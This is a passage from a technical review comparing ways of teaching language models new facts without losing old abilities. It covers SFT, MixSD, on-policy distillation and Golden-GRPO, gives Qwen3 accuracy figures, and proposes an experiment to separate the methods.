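Some of the damage from SFT came from its training targets, which were short statements with no reasoning. The trained models began to answer other questions in the same way. Qwen3-8B fell from 91.8 to 29.3 per cent on school mathematics, where writing out the steps helps, but only from 86.6 to 81.7 per cent on programming. The 1.7-billion-parameter model answered 60 per cent of the questions in a general knowledge test with little or no reasoning. It sometimes inserted invented names from its training data, such as "Ormavel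 Valley" in reply to an arithmetic question.

The length of MixSD's answers complicates the explanation that it works because its wording is likely under the model. For Qwen3-8B, 41.7 per cent of the tokens in the SFT answers had a probability below 0.034 per cent, against 3.5 per cent in the MixSD answers. But the MixSD answers contained almost as many of these tokens (1,000 against 1,027), spread through about twelve times as much text. The additional text may have protected the model by giving it continued practice at writing full answers, as replaying old material would. Training on equally long answers in another model's wording could separate the two explanations.

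### Restoring behaviour after learning documents

A developer can also teach the facts first and repair the damage afterwards. *On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025), an article from Thinking Machines, describes an attempt to turn Qwen3-8B into an assistant that knows the company's internal documents. The table gives percentage accuracy on questions about the documents and on IFEval, which tests instruction following.

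| Model | Questions about the documents | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18 | 85 |
| Trained on documents only | 43 | 45 |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36 | 79 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 41 | 83 |

Training on the documents alone more than doubled the model's knowledge score but nearly halved its instruction-following score. Mixing in chat answers that Qwen3-8B wrote itself prevented most of the loss, though no mixture prevented all of it. In the last stage, the trained model answered general chat prompts and the original Qwen3-8B acted as the teacher. This brought the instruction-following score back to 83 per cent.

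The final stage used no documents, and its teacher had never seen them, so the distillation can't have taught the model anything about the company. The rise from 36 to 41 per cent on the knowledge test must have come from better use of facts the model had already learned, much as RL on one set of questions improves recall of other facts. The reverse divergence suits this task because the trained model is still fairly likely to produce the behaviour that needs restoring.

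Lu also suggests why a model can forget when it trains on answers it wrote earlier, which Chen and colleagues observed. Fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on its own sampled answers lowered its instruction-following score at every practical learning rate. According to Lu, each batch is a slightly uneven sample of what the model would write, so the first updates change the model and the rest of the data becomes off-policy. A fixed teacher that scores fresh answers corrects this drift.

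### The comparison with RL that is missing

A model can learn new facts without an explicit reward if something else supplies the right answer. In SDFT the answer comes from the teacher's prompt, in MixSD from the informed version of the model, and in the Thinking Machines experiment from the documents. The loss must also push strongly towards tokens to which the student assigns low probability, as the forward divergence and the SFT loss do. Training on the student's own text seems to matter more for keeping old abilities and carrying out several steps than for storing a fact. The evidence on the effect of likely wording is weaker, because studies have changed wording and answer length together.

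None of these experiments compares self-distillation with RL on the same new facts. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues describe the two methods as complementary and include no RL baseline in the disaster experiment. Plain GRPO would be a weak baseline there, because the untrained model answered nothing correctly, and Hou, An and colleagues found that models learn almost nothing through GRPO from questions they never answer correctly. A fair comparison would use Golden-GRPO, which also receives a supplied answer.

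Golden-GRPO's supplied answers are already in the model's own words, and SFT on the same answers did much worse, so wording can't explain Golden-GRPO's lead over SFT. Fresh rollouts or the strong KL penalty could still explain it, even if the reward contributed nothing.

An experiment could settle this by teaching copies of one model the same invented biographies using SFT, forward-divergence distillation on the teacher's text, the same distillation on the student's text, and Golden-GRPO. All four methods would need the same source documents, a similar number of training answers and equally strong KL penalties. The tests would cover reversed questions, inferences and general abilities. If Golden-GRPO still did better than distillation on the student's text, the reward would be the most likely reason.
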